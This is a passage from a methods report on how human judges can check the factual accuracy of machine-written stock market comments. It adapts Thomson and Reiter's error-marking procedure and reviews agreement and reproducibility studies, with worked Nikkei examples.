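Written definitions help only if the judges read them. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. The researchers tried a glossary but dropped it because people who already knew the word didn't always look it up. Judges who follow markets may not look up familiar words like "sharply" and "rebounded" either. Printing the relevant rule beside each comment, with the price changes already calculated, is probably safer.

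The rules below are proposals, and a news desk with a different house style could reasonably change them.

| Wording | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time of a figure | Use the time that the comment states or implies, or else the latest price at publication. | At 9:05 on 29 January, "opened 86 yen higher" is right. "Is up 86 yen" is wrong, because the gain was by then 22 yen. |
| Rounding | Allow half a unit of the last printed digit against raw data, and one unit when recomputing from rounded figures. | One comment's level and gain put the previous close at 16,930, while another's put it at 16,931. Accept both. |
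| "More than" a round number | Right up to the next round number, imprecise beyond it. | For a gain of 421 yen, "more than 400" is right, "more than 200" imprecise and "more than 500" wrong. |
| Points and percentages | Treat the number and its unit as one claim. | A gain of 421 yen to 16,349 is 2.6%. "Up 2.6 points" is wrong. |
| Comparison base | Measure from the previous day's close unless the comment names another base. | On 24 January 2023, "the S&P 500 gained 15.21 points" is wrong. "Closed 15.21 points above its opening value" is right. |
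| "Rebounded" and "continued to rise" | Both need a rise today. "Rebounded" also needs a fall the day before, and "continued to rise" a rise. | For the 421-yen gain, which followed a rise, "continued to rise" is right and "rebounded" wrong. |
| "Sharply" | Set a minimum percentage move from the news desk's own past comments. | With a minimum of 2%, "rose sharply" is right for a 2.6% gain and wrong for 0.5%. |
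| Causes | Check whether the event happened, then whether a news report from that day links it to the move. | "Up on a weaker yen" is wrong if the yen strengthened. If it weakened but no report makes the link, the cause is not checkable. |

The "more than" rule follows Murakami and colleagues' distinction between imprecise and incorrect figures. Comments with imprecise figures get a separate label, so they are still recorded but don't count as errors.

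Checking times takes more care when a comment describes earlier trading in the session. In their later study on choosing examples for prompts, Kawarada and colleagues print a machine-written comment that Tokyo stocks were "up more than 200 yen at one point". To check it, a judge needs the highest price so far that day, but a series with one price every five minutes can miss a short peak. In their 2020 paper, Hamazono and colleagues gave their model the first, lowest, highest and last price of each interval because the index can move a long way in five minutes. Judges should also have the high and low for each interval.

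The right movement term can change several times in a day. Murakami and colleagues show a session in which the Nikkei opened with a "continued fall" and "turned to rise" at 9:29. At midday it was down 5 yen at 19,386, again a "continued fall", and it closed up 102 yen at 19,494, a "rebound". "Turned to rise" describes a change within the session, so it needs a rule that an earlier price that day was below the previous close and the latest price is above it. A phrase such as "the first rise in three days" needs a rule about whether today counts. If it does, the index must have fallen on the two days before.

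The news desk's own usage gives only a rough minimum for the size of move that "sharply" can describe. One human comment says the Nikkei "continues to rise substantially" after a gain of 276 yen (2.4%) to 11,662. The human headline for the 421-yen gain (2.6%) has no such word, so leaving it out should never count as an error. An evaluator could collect past comments that contain "sharply" and set the minimum at the move that 95% of them exceed, so that judges reject only clear misuse.

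Some vague words don't correspond to any number. Thomson and colleagues' annotators rejected a human writer's description of a basketball team as "desperate", because the team had won half its games and a quarter of the season remained. This is a difference of opinion between people who know the game. "Cautious optimism" in a market report is similar, and a judge should be able to mark it as opinion without calling it true or false.

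Causal claims often mix checkable facts with explanations that nobody can look up. In the fine-tuned model's midday headline, for example, a judge can use US share prices and exchange rates to check that Wall Street declined and that the yen's weakening paused. But price data don't record why people sold, so the judge would need a news report from that day to support the claim of profit-taking, and the report may only repeat a trader's guess.

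The instructions should also limit how long a judge searches. Thomson and colleagues asked their annotators to go back no more than five games, and their "not checkable" label includes statements that would take too long to verify. For market comments, the limit could be the seven daily closes plus a short search of one news archive. A judge could not confirm within that limit a human-written headline that reports the highest close in four years and five months, but may still be able to refute it, because one higher close in the past week is enough to show it's false. Some of the basketball annotators reasoned this way, concluding that a team that had lost its last five games could not have won four of its last eight.

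Judges should count uncheckable claims separately. Thomson and colleagues found that such claims were almost always false in machine-written reports, probably because the systems had no data to base them on. Human writers had watched the games or knew the history. Counting every uncheckable claim as an error would therefore be roughly fair to those systems but not to people. In Aoki and colleagues' results, this would count 41 of the 46 outside mentions by human writers as errors.

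### A verdict, a count or a rating

The simplest question to ask judges is whether the whole comment is accurate. This works well for one-sentence comments, and the answers give the share of comments with at least one error, which an editor would want to know. But a comment that says "rebounded" instead of "extended its gains" then counts the same as one that reverses the direction of the move. The question is also of little use for long reports. Thomson and Reiter's basketball systems averaged at least 15 errors per report, so nearly every report would fail, and the answers could not be used to tell a bad system from a slightly better one.

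Counting facts gives more detail. Thomson and Reiter describe an earlier evaluation in which people read single sentences from basketball reports and counted the facts that the game data supported and those it contradicted. Yang and colleagues check their KAHAN reports with a similar automatic method, which splits the text into the smallest separate facts and verifies each one.

The result depends on how the judge divides the sentence. Take the comment that the Nikkei turned down and was 421 yen lower at 16,349, when it had in fact risen by 421. The level is right, and so is the size of the change. "Turned down" also correctly implies a rise the day before. Only today's direction is wrong, so the data support three facts out of four, and the comment scores 75% while telling its readers the opposite of what happened. A count should therefore appear next to a verdict on the whole comment. It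 also needs a third column for claims that the data neither support nor contradict. (Marking the exact words that are wrong, the subject of the next section, makes it clearer what each judge counted.)

With ratings, judges score the whole text on a scale. The financial experts who worked with Fons and colleagues scored yearly index reports from 1 to 5, with separate scores for consistency with the data, coherence and fluency. Separate scores are sensible because a smooth style can otherwise raise the score for accuracy. But a 4 for consistency has no fixed meaning. One expert might deduct a point for a misplaced decimal and another only for a reversed trend. Thomson and colleagues consider ratings better suited to shorter texts because many different errors are hard to sum up in one number. Yet for a single headline, a five-point accuracy scale adds little to a yes-or-no judgement. Ratings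 seem most useful for qualities that come in degrees, such as coherence.

### Choosing between two comments

In a later study by Kawarada and colleagues, two native Japanese speakers compared pairs of comments for 30 randomly chosen inputs. They decided which comment was more correct and, as a separate question, which was more fluent, and they could call a tie. The comments came from three systems. The strongest was gpt-3.5-turbo, prompted with ten worked examples that came from the same time of day as the new comment and had similar price movements. The other two were a fine-tuned BART model and a prompt with random examples.

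| First system and second system | First more correct | Second more correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prompt and fine-tuned model | 36.7% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Best prompt and random examples | 43.3% | 10.0% | 46.7% |
| Fine-tuned model and random examples | 36.7% | 13.3% | 50.0% |

The judges found all the comments fluent, so every pair tied on fluency. It was still worth asking about fluency separately, because the ties show that style did not decide the verdicts on correctness.

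The best prompt was clearly ahead, and both of its leads were statistically significant. The judges agreed only moderately on correctness, with a kappa of 0.472, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An unclear standard may have contributed to the disagreement. Kawarada and colleagues describe correctness in their introduction as agreement with the input series, but when they describe the evaluation, they define it as having no contradictions with "the reference facts".

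In one of their printed examples, the reference reports a continued rise back to the 16,000-yen mark. The best prompt produced a comment that also reported a continued rise, with a gain of 184 yen and a close of 16,015. The comment doesn't contradict the reference, but a judge can't confirm the 184-yen gain from the reference alone. If the true gain had been 84 yen, a judge with only the reference would still have passed the comment.

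The larger problem is that a tie doesn't show whether the comments were accurate. Judges will call a tie when both comments are right, but also when both report a fall on a day the index rose. The percentages in the first row correspond to 11 wins, 3 losses and 16 ties. Suppose exactly one comment was right whenever a judge picked a winner. The best prompt was then right 27 times out of 30 (90%) if both comments were right in every tie, but only 11 times (37%) if both were wrong in every tie. For the fine-tuned model, the range is 10% to 63%.

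Even these limits may be too narrow, because a comment judged "more correct" may still contain an error. If one comment reverses the direction and another gets only the previous day wrong, a judge would reasonably choose the second.

The earlier study hints at where in the range the true figure lies. In that study, the judge found 7 of 30 comments from a fine-tuned BART model consistent with the reference. If the fine-tuned model was also right 7 times here, 3 of those were its wins and the other 4 were ties in which both comments were right. Both comments would then be wrong in the remaining 12 ties, and the best prompt would be right 15 times out of 30, in its 11 wins and those 4 ties. This is only a rough guess, since the two studies used different samples and asked different questions, but a system that beats its rival by 11 to 3 could well be wrong half the time.

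To solve this, the evaluator could let judges choose among four answers: only the first comment is accurate, only the second is, both are, or neither is. Judges would still read the comments in pairs, and the evaluator would get an error rate for each system as well as a comparison.

The wording of the choice matters as much as its form. Yang and colleagues asked a trader with eight years' experience and an analyst with three years' experience to rank reports from three systems on 30 sets of market data. The experts didn't know which system had written each report, and they ranked by "usefulness for investment decision-making". That is a good question for a product team, but it can't replace a fact check, because a busy trader may well prefer a confident report with a wrong figure to a dull one with no wrong figures. Yang and colleagues rightly measured factual accuracy separately.

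### Two expert evaluations with opposite gaps

Murakami et al. and Aoki et al. each had one finance specialist score 100 comments per system for "informativeness", but they asked the specialists almost opposite questions.

In the 2017 study, the judge saw the prices alongside machine-written and human comments, without knowing who or what had written each comment. A comment scored 1 for informativeness if it properly described an important price movement or the outline of one, and 0 otherwise. The judge also scored fluency as 0 or 1, from the text alone. The judge did not check whether outside information was correct. Murakami and colleagues considered this fair because no system could get such information from the prices.

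| Source of 100 comments | Informative | Fluent | With outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 95 | 95 | 25 |
| Best system | 85 | 93 | 1 |
| Plain encoder-decoder | 28 | 100 | 6 |

The last column shows that the instruction hid very little in this case. Only one comment from the best system contained outside information, so the score missed at most one invented cause. The instruction mainly affected the human comments, a quarter of which contained something the judge could not have checked against the prices. But the same instruction would leave a serious gap in an evaluation of later systems. The two that Aoki and colleagues tested only a year later mentioned outside information in about half of their comments.

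A score of 0 for informativeness is also hard to interpret. At the opening on 21 July 2016, the human headline reported a gain of more than 200 yen. The plain encoder-decoder wrote that the index had opened with a continued rise and a gain of over 100 yen, and the judge gave it a 0. The statement about the gain was literally true. The judge may have found the comment too imprecise or rejected "continued rise", but the score doesn't show which. Some of the 72 comments that scored 0 may therefore have been accurate but uninformative.

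Aoki and colleagues' expert judged only the outside information in each comment. The expert used the label "subtle" for mentions that were neither correct nor wrong, which sensibly kept unknowns apart from errors. This also meant that the expert's own knowledge of the news had little effect on the labels, since a mention of Brexit, which the ten series did not cover, was "subtle" even if the expert remembered the day well. The labels did not cover whether the comment described the Nikkei's own movement correctly, so a comment that reversed the direction and gave no cause would have been labeled as having no outside information.

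In Aoki and colleagues' study, the model with only Nikkei prices wrote that Tokyo stocks had opened over 300 yen higher, helped by a cheaper yen and a rise in US stocks. The human headline for the same opening gives the same movement and gain, but cites easing concerns about Brexit as the reason. A judge following Murakami and colleagues' instructions would have ignored the causes and very likely given the comment a 1. Aoki and colleagues cite it as an example of an error because US stocks had not risen. An evaluator can catch both kinds of mistake by asking first whether the movement and figures are right, then whether each outside claim is right, wrong or not checkable.

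## Marking each error in the text

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which words the judge objected to, so nobody else can check it. In 2020, Thomson and Reiter designed a procedure in which judges mark the exact words that are wrong, sort each error into a category and write down what the text should have said. The researchers developed it for basketball reports of about 300 words, but most of it also suits market comments.

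### The procedure

1. Candidates take a screening test. They mark a text in which the researchers have already found the errors, and they pass if they find at least 70% of them.
2. Three judges separately check each text against what really happened and highlight every error span.
3. For each span, the judge chooses one of six categories and gives a correction, such as "should be 46", with an explanation where it helps.
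4. If there is more than one way to correct a sentence, the judge chooses the one that needs the fewest marks.
5. A researcher merges the three sets of marks. An error goes on the final list if at least two judges marked it, and the majority also decides its category.

Candidates had to find 14 of the 20 known errors in the screening text. Thomson and Reiter (2022), in *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study*, explain that they did not require more because some of the known errors were matters of opinion, such as whether a team had dominated.

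The corrections take time, but they make the marks much easier to trust. A judge who writes "should be 457" has had to do the subtraction, and anyone can repeat it.

The rule about the fewest marks matters when a system reports one index's figures under another's name. Suppose a system writes that the Dow Jones fell 30.14 points to 11,334.27 on 24 January 2023. Those figures are the Nasdaq Composite's fall and close that day, so changing the name corrects the whole sentence, and the judge should mark one error. The judge could instead mark the verb and both figures, since the Dow rose 104.40 points to 33,733.96, but that would make three errors.

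These are the six categories, with market examples in place of the basketball ones:

| Category | What it covers | Market example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | a wrong figure, in digits or in words | "up 475 yen" for a gain of 457 |
| Name | a wrong person, place, organisation or day of the week | "Dow Jones" for the Nasdaq Composite |
| Word | any other wrong word | "fell" for "rose" |
| Context | words that are literally true but lead the reader to a false conclusion | "Most indices fell. The Dow moved 104 points", when the Dow rose |
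| Not checkable | a statement that nobody can check, or that would take too long | "investors were nervous" |
| Other | anything else, as a last resort | "gains more than 0 yen" |

Thomson and Reiter also tried categories from linguistics, such as "incorrect referring expression", but some judges struggled to understand them.

Some errors fit two categories, so judges need an order of priority. Names always come first and numbers second. Thomson and Reiter (2021) then put word errors ahead of context errors, while Thomson and colleagues (2023) do the reverse. Either order would work if all the judges use the same one.

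### The basketball trial

Thomson and Reiter tested the procedure on 21 reports, seven from each of three systems, averaging 289 words. Eighteen people took the screening test. Ten made no effort, four tried and failed, and three of the four who passed then marked all 21 reports.

They found 418 errors, about 20 per report. Each judge received $8 per report, assuming about 25 minutes of work. With Amazon's 20% fee, three judges cost $28.80 per report, or about $1.45 per error on the final list. Each report also took half an hour of a researcher's time. In earlier tests, using five judges cost considerably more and changed the results little.

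The published table of disagreements shows how often a judge overlooked something that the other two had marked:

| Category on the final list | Errors | All three judges agreed | All marked it, but not in the same category | One judge did not mark it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184 | 124 | 18 | 42 (23%) |
| Name | 105 | 75 | 9 | 21 (20%) |
| Word | 80 | 29 | 24 | 27 (34%) |
| Context | 19 | 7 | 3 | 9 (47%) |
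| Not checkable | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 (33%) |
| Other | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 (67%) |
| No majority for any category | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 (67%) |
| Total | 418 | 237 | 64 | 117 (28%) |

In 117 cases, more than a quarter of the total, one of the three judges had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter reviewed these and concluded that most were real errors the judge had missed. Even with number errors, which a judge can check against a table, one of the three judges missed the error in 23% of cases. The true rate must be higher, because errors that two judges missed were left off the final list.

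Thomson and Reiter report a kappa of 0.79, which is high, but it seems to measure only how well judges agreed on the category of errors they had all marked. The figures in their table give 0.79 if we leave out every case in which a judge marked nothing or gave no category. If a missed error counts as a disagreement, kappa drops to about 0.58. Judges who noticed the same error usually agreed on what kind it was, but they found it harder to notice errors than to categorize them.

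They had also cleaned the data before making the table. They treated two marks as the same if one judge highlighted "Boston Celtics" and another "the Boston Celtics". They also corrected the category where a judge had plainly broken a rule, for example by calling a wrong day of the week a word error. This is reasonable if the goal is a good list of errors, but it makes the judges look more consistent than they were.

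### What the 2023 follow-up changed

The follow-up by Thomson and colleagues keeps the six categories and the majority rule but makes the merging more formal. For each error, a "curator" separately records how many judges found the underlying problem, how many chose the same category, and how many marked the same words.

The larger change is a second check of the finished list. By then the researchers had 90 marked reports with 1,836 errors. In 1,040 cases all three judges had marked identical words and chosen the same category, and the researchers accepted these without further checking. They showed the other 796 one at a time to four people, who decided whether each was really an error. At least three of the four confirmed 759 (95%), and the researchers treated the remaining 37 as invalid or disputed. Three of the four were the original judges. They didn't see their earlier marks, but someone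 who misunderstood a basketball term the first time could easily misunderstand it again.

This second check also showed how accurate each judge was. Between 92% and 98% of a judge's marks were correct, and each judge found between 82% and 87% of the verified errors. Any two judges together found at least 96%. These recall figures could be too low, because a judge seems to get credit only for marking the same words as the final list. But the list comes from the same judges, so it leaves out any error that all three missed, which could make the figures too high.

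Planted errors avoid the second problem because the researchers know where they are. Thomson and colleagues expected few real errors in 40 human-written reports, so they planted 355, mainly to keep the judges alert. Of these, 94% were found by at least two of the three judges. That is a good result, but the researchers deliberately planted only simple errors, such as a teammate's name in place of the right player's or "loss" in place of "win". Misleading statements would probably be harder to find.

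The 2022 study examines whether the procedure gives similar results when repeated. The 90 reports came from three rounds, which used the same judges and three systems but different games.

| Errors per report | Round 1 (21 reports) | Round 2 (39 reports) | Round 3 (30 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.62 | 20.56 | 20.73 |
| Number | 8.86 | 7.38 | 7.47 |
| Name | 5.33 | 5.26 | 7.07 |
| Word | 4.43 | 6.18 | 4.67 |
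| Context | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Not checkable | 0.19 | 0.85 | 1.27 |

The totals are within 6% of each other, but the count of uncheckable statements rose almost sevenfold. Thomson and Reiter had clarified the instructions for that category between rounds, which may explain part of the rise. Totals for individual systems varied more than the overall total. One system went from 21.57 errors per report in the first round to 26.60 in the third, so a difference of that size between two systems may mean little if each has only a few reports.

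### A market comment marked by three judges

To see how this works on market text, take the day for which Kawarada and colleagues print four human comments. The previous close was about 16,931 yen. The Nikkei stood at 17,243 at midday, was up more than 500 yen at 14:00, and closed at 17,388, up 457. Suppose that a system writes:

"The Nikkei 225 rose for a third straight day, closing 475 yen higher at 17,388 after an afternoon sell-off, as a weaker yen lifted exporters."

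A judge goes through the sentence claim by claim:

| Words | Lookup or sum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "rose" | 17,388 − 16,931 = +457 | right |
| "a third straight day" | The human closing comment calls this the first rise in three days, so the index fell on the two days before. | wrong |
| "475 yen higher" | 17,388 − 475 = 16,913, which is 18 yen below the previous close | wrong, should be 457 |
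| "at 17,388" | same as the closing price | right |
| "an afternoon sell-off" | Midday to close: 17,388 − 17,243 = +145. At 14:00 the index was above 16,931 + 500 = 17,431, so it then fell by more than 43. | disputable |
| "a weaker yen lifted exporters" | The Nikkei prices contain no exchange rates and no prices for single companies. | not checkable from prices |

Here the judge can easily check the run of gains against the human comment. Without that comment, the judge would subtract each of the last three closes from the one after it. The gap of 18 yen is too large to come from rounding, which can explain a difference of only 1 yen.

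"Sell-off" is harder to judge. If "more than 500" means less than 600, the index fell by between 43 and 143 yen after 14:00, or 0.2% to 0.8%. Some traders might call the upper end of that range a sell-off. But the index still ended the afternoon well above its midday level, and the word would probably make a reader think it ended lower. The five-minute prices would show the exact size of the fall, but they wouldn't settle whether the word fits.

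For the cause, suppose that the yen weakened and exporters rose, but the judges find no news report that connects the two.

Their marks might then look like this (the judges are invented):

| Problem | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run of gains | "third": number | "a third straight day": number | "straight": word | error, found by 3 of 3; number |
| Size of the gain | "475": number | "475": number | no mark | error, found by 2 of 3; number |
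| Sell-off | "sell-off": word | "after an afternoon sell-off": context | no mark | error, found by 2 of 3; no majority for a category |
| Cause | "a weaker yen lifted exporters": not checkable | "lifted": not checkable | "as a weaker yen lifted exporters": not checkable | not checkable, 3 of 3 |

The merged list has three errors and one uncheckable claim. The curator sees that all three judges found the same problem with the run of gains, although no two marked the same words. The curator labels it a number error because two of the three judges did, which fits Thomson and Reiter's practice of counting ordinals as numbers. The correction is "for the first time in three days".

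Judge C overlooked the swapped digits in 475, but the other two judges caught the error. With only one judge, it would have had a fair chance of going unmarked.

"Sell-off" counts as an error by a single vote. If judge B had let it pass, the same sentence would have two errors instead of three. Thomson and Reiter distinguish between words with an exact definition, such as "out-scored", and fuzzy words, such as "strong". Their judges sometimes disagreed about "led" because a player can lead in points and still have a weaker game overall. Unlike "rebounded", "sell-off" has no exact definition. If an evaluator reports errors in the two kinds of words separately, readers can see which count depends very little on the judges' opinions and which depends heavily on them.

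### One error or two

Judges can agree on what is wrong and still count the errors differently. In the basketball trial, a system wrote that a player "led the bench" when he had started the game and played badly. Some judges marked this as one error, while others marked two because he had neither led nor been on the bench.

The comment at the start of this report has the same problem, since it says that the Nikkei "reversed course, falling 421 yen" on a day when it extended its gains. Both phrases need correcting, but one wrong sign accounts for both. Under Thomson and Reiter's rule, a score such as 30-20 counts as two errors if both numbers are wrong, so a judge who follows the rule strictly would also count two here.

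Some errors follow from an earlier one. Suppose the sentence in the worked example had given the gain as "475 yen, or 2.8%". The right percentage is 2.7%, but 2.8% would be correct if the gain were 475 yen. Thomson and Reiter ask a similar question about a report that names the wrong team and then refers to it as "they": whether the pronoun counts as a second error. This is one of the points they think better instructions should settle.

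One solution is to mark both errors and record that the second depends on the first. The evaluator can then publish both the number of wrong places, which an editor needs to know to repair the text, and the number of separate faults that caused them, which interests a developer more. The 2023 paper mentions linking related errors as a possible extension, but the researchers did not try it.

Sometimes even the rule about the fewest marks doesn't help much. A basketball system produced a sentence about "Dwyane Dragic", a player who does not exist. Two judges took this to mean Goran Dragić and marked seven errors, while the third took it to mean Lou Williams and marked nine. The rule favours the seven, but correcting the nine would change fewer characters, and no judge has time to work through every possible correction. Such disagreements should be less common with a market system that calculates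 its figures in ordinary code, if the developers log which prices went into each figure, because the judge could then look up which index the sentence was about.

### Severity and nonsense

By default, every error on the list counts equally. Thomson and colleagues suggest that evaluators who need to distinguish between errors can add a severity label, such as "critical" or "non-critical", as other researchers have done for medical notes. They point out that the size of a numerical error is a poor guide to its severity. If a player had 9 rebounds, reporting 10 may be worse than reporting 8, because 10 is the threshold for a "double-double", a standard mark of a good game.

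The most important threshold in market comments is zero. If the Nikkei rose 2 yen, a comment that reports a fall of 2 yen and one that reports a gain of 6 yen are both off by 4 yen, but only the first gets the direction wrong. In the worked example, writing 475 for 457 is an error of about 0.1% of the index, and most readers would probably mind it less than the false run of gains, even though both are number errors. Severity therefore needs a label separate from the error category.

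Thomson and colleagues also propose asking judges whether an error reduces their trust in the system. This could separate a wrong figure from a debatable opinion, though the answers seem likely to vary a good deal between judges.

Specific errors are hard to mark in a sentence that makes no sense. One basketball system wrote of "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a 118-0 record in a playoff series, about a game that was not in the playoffs. So much was wrong that judges struggled to mark individual errors. Thomson and Reiter considered a separate category for nonsense but found it hard to define, and the 2023 paper puts such phrases under "other". For market comments, it would be simplest to mark a nonsensical sentence once, as a whole, and report how many there were. Otherwise one such sentence could add more than ten errors to a system's count.

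### A version with four categories

More recent work has simplified the categories. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, had human judges and GPT-4 look for errors in texts that open language models had written from data, and both found at least one error in more than 80% of them. Song and colleagues build on that work in their 2026 study and use four categories:

- Incorrect fact: the text contradicts the data. This replaces number, name and word.
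- Not checkable: the data neither confirm nor contradict the statement.
- Misleading: the statement is not strictly false but suggests something false. This is close to the old context category.
- Other: bad grammar, repetition or irrelevant remarks.

The new categories resemble the old ones more in name than in meaning. Song and colleagues check against the input data, so a true statement from outside the data is "not checkable" and the judge doesn't search for it. In the worked example, the claim about the yen would get that label immediately. Judges would no longer disagree over whether "third straight day" is a number error or a word error, because both are now incorrect facts. They would still disagree about the sell-off, which one would call incorrect and another misleading.

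The "Other" category has also become much broader. Thomson and Reiter used it as a last resort, but here it includes faults of style, so the total number of errors no longer measures accuracy alone. An evaluator who wants to count only factual errors should leave "Other" out of the total.

Three of the researchers marked 240 texts this way. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can also compare counts.

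| Category | Which words are wrong | Number of errors in a text | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| All errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

These judges were experienced researchers in the field, yet they agreed only weakly on which words were wrong. Some of this disagreement is harmless, since one judge might mark "5000 mAh" for a phone's battery and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". But their agreement on misleading statements was no better than chance at any level, so different span boundaries can't be the only reason they disagreed on that category.

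*Real-World Summarization* (2025) also reports that two groups of human judges can mark similar numbers of errors but quite different sets of them. In one comparison, the groups marked 176 and 154 errors. Their marks scored 0.34 for overlap, where 1 would mean that all of them overlapped, and only 0.20 when the categories had to match too.

Song and colleagues averaged the three judges' counts for each system instead of merging their marks into one list. This saves a lot of work and is enough to compare systems. But without a merged list there is no agreed judgment on any particular sentence, so the results would be of little use to an editor or to someone who wants to test an automatic check.

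### From basketball to markets

The procedure should carry over well to market comments, which, like basketball reports, are full of names, figures and comparisons that a judge can look up. The rules about corrections and merging are not specific to sport. Thomson and colleagues tried the procedure on a German basketball report, a baseball report and two short texts about Wikipedia tables. For a table about US senators they separated dates from other names, and they suggest that financial news might need a category for wrong company names. The texts they tried are single examples, and none is a market comment.

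Market commentary probably differs from basketball reports most in how many causes it gives. Only 6 of the 418 errors in the first basketball trial were uncheckable statements. In the study by Aoki and colleagues described earlier, about half of the market comments mentioned something outside the Nikkei prices, and the expert could not tell whether most of those mentions were correct. The uncheckable category, rarely used in basketball, could therefore be among the most used in market commentary. The kappa of 0.79 mostly reflects agreement on names and numbers, and there is no good reason to expect the same agreement on causes.

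Unlike the score of a finished game, prices keep changing, so each judge needs the time of the comment as well as the day's prices.

The time a judge needs per comment is hard to predict. The basketball judges checked about 12 words a minute. At that speed, a 20-word comment would take less than two minutes. But a judge also has to find the right day's prices for every comment, which takes as long for one sentence as for a whole report. Showing the prices and the calculated changes next to each comment would save much of this time.

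Judges may also find it harder to stay alert than they did with the basketball reports, which had 20 errors each. Someone who checks a good system may read dozens of accurate comments in a row and start to skim. Planted errors could help, as they did with the human-written reports, if they resemble real mistakes. Two swapped digits or "rebounded" in place of "extended its gains" would test judges better than a closing price that is wrong by thousands of yen.

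An omission leaves no words to mark, so the evaluator has to ask about omissions separately.

Judges also need a rule for Japanese movement terms. It is easiest to tell them to mark the whole term and let the correction show which half was wrong. *Zoku-shin* (extended its gains) and *zoku-raku* (continued to fall) share their first half, and only the second half gives today's direction, so one judge might mark half of the term and another all of it. A similar problem arose in the German report, where the judge wanted to mark only the "second" in *zweitbeste* ("second-best") but could not, because it is part of a longer word.

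## Choosing judges, sample size and statistics

Even with clear rules and categories, other judges may reach a different result. Laboratories in several countries have tested this in the ReproHum project by repeating published human evaluations of language systems. Checks of factual accuracy have been among the hardest to repeat.

### Repeating a check with new judges

Few published evaluations can be repeated. Belz, Thomson and colleagues reported in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023) that only 13% of papers had experiments that were practical to repeat and enough obtainable information to do so. All but one of the experiments they then selected had flaws that made repeating them questionable. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) covers 117 comparisons based on rating scales, from 41 papers at one 2019 conference. Most of the experiments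 used 100 texts or fewer, and 34% did not report how many people rated each text.

*ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier study whose task is close to what an evaluator of market comments would do. Two judges read 300 machine-written definitions of scientific terms, 100 from each of three systems, and decided whether each contained a factual error. They could search the web. The table compares the shares of definitions they flagged with those in the original study.

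| System | Both judges: original | Both judges: repeat | At least one judge: original | At least one judge: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM reranker | 16% | 57% | 38% | 78% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% | 52% | 78% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% | 86% | 78% |

In the original study, the SVM reranker was clearly the most accurate system. In the repeat, it did worst on one measure and tied on the other. Both pairs of judges read the same texts, so chance in the selection of texts can't explain the change. The new judges, doctoral students in psychology, reported spending about three hours on the task, or 36 seconds per definition, although the organisers had allowed six.

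Florescu and colleagues also recruited judges who knew the subject. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 for two medical students on 174 medical definitions and 0.79 for two physicists on 42 physics definitions, compared with 0.47 for the psychologists on the full set. The comparison is imperfect because the sets differ, but it suggests that subject knowledge helps. It helped less with severity, on which even the physicists reached only 0.37.

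*Some lessons learned reproducing human evaluation of a data-to-text system* (González-Corbelle, Alonso-Moral and Bugarín-Diz, 2023) describes another repeat, in which crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) counted the facts in basketball sentences that the game data supported or contradicted. For human-written reports, the average number of contradicted facts rose from 0.07 in the original study to 0.66. For a template program, which copies its figures from the data, it rose from 0.08 to 0.90. Most of the extra contradictions were probably the workers' own mistakes. Every worker had completed at least 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 98%, so a good record on the platform does not guarantee accurate counts.

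*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 such sets of results. It measures the spread between the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their mean, corrected for small samples, and treats anything above about 30 as poor. The spread was 59 for the scientific definitions and 85 for the contradicted facts, but 12 for the supported facts, which the same crowdworkers counted in the same sentences.

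The measure exaggerates this contrast, because a small change looks very large when the mean is close to zero. Still, confirming facts does seem easier to repeat than finding errors. Evaluations with more judges and fewer possible answers tended to repeat better, but the count of contradicted facts repeated poorly even with more than 130 workers in every round.

Similar scores don't guarantee the same conclusion either. In *Human Evaluation Reproduction Report for Data-to-text Generation with Macro Planning*, Arvan and Parde repeated another part of the same basketball study, in which people chose the more concise, coherent or grammatical text. The new results correlated highly with the originals, but Arvan and Parde considered them insufficient to conclude that the proposed system was better.

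Thomson and Belz (2024), in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*, attribute many mistakes in human evaluations to people carrying out the steps by hand, and argue for automating as much as is practical. With market comments, someone who sorts one column of a spreadsheet without the others can easily pair a comment with the wrong day. A script can draw the sample, attach the right prices, shuffle the comments and store every verdict.

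### Choosing and preparing judges

To check a level, a change and a movement term, a judge needs to know the market's trading hours, the difference between points and per cent, and the rule that a day's change starts from the previous close. A careful person can learn this in an hour or so. Checking a stated cause takes more knowledge, because the judge must know where to find the day's news and recognise when a report only repeats a trader's guess. For Japanese comments, judges also need to read the original, since a translation can change the verdict.

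Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, describes a shift from ratings by crowdworkers to knowledgeable people marking specific problems. One reason is that crowdworkers may use a language model to do the task, in which case the evaluator would pay for a model's judgments and report them as human. Thomson and Reiter found good judges on a crowdwork platform, but only after limiting the task to workers with the platform's "masters" rating and a US bachelor's degree.

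Their screening test, with its 70% pass mark, counts only the errors that a candidate finds. A test for market judges should also include accurate comments, because people, like model judges, can flag these as wrong. If 1% of a system's comments are wrong, a judge who catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of the accurate ones will report an error rate of 2.8%.

After screening, the judges can mark a practice batch separately and then discuss where they differed. The evaluator then revises and finalizes the instructions, and leaves the practice batch out of the results.

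Judges should not know which system wrote a comment, or whether a person did. The people who built a system should not judge it. Even with the names removed, a fine-tuned model can have a recognisable style, so it is worth asking judges at the end to guess which system wrote each comment. Judges save time if they see all the comments for one set of prices together, but the first comment may influence how they read the next. Rotating the order puts each system first equally often.

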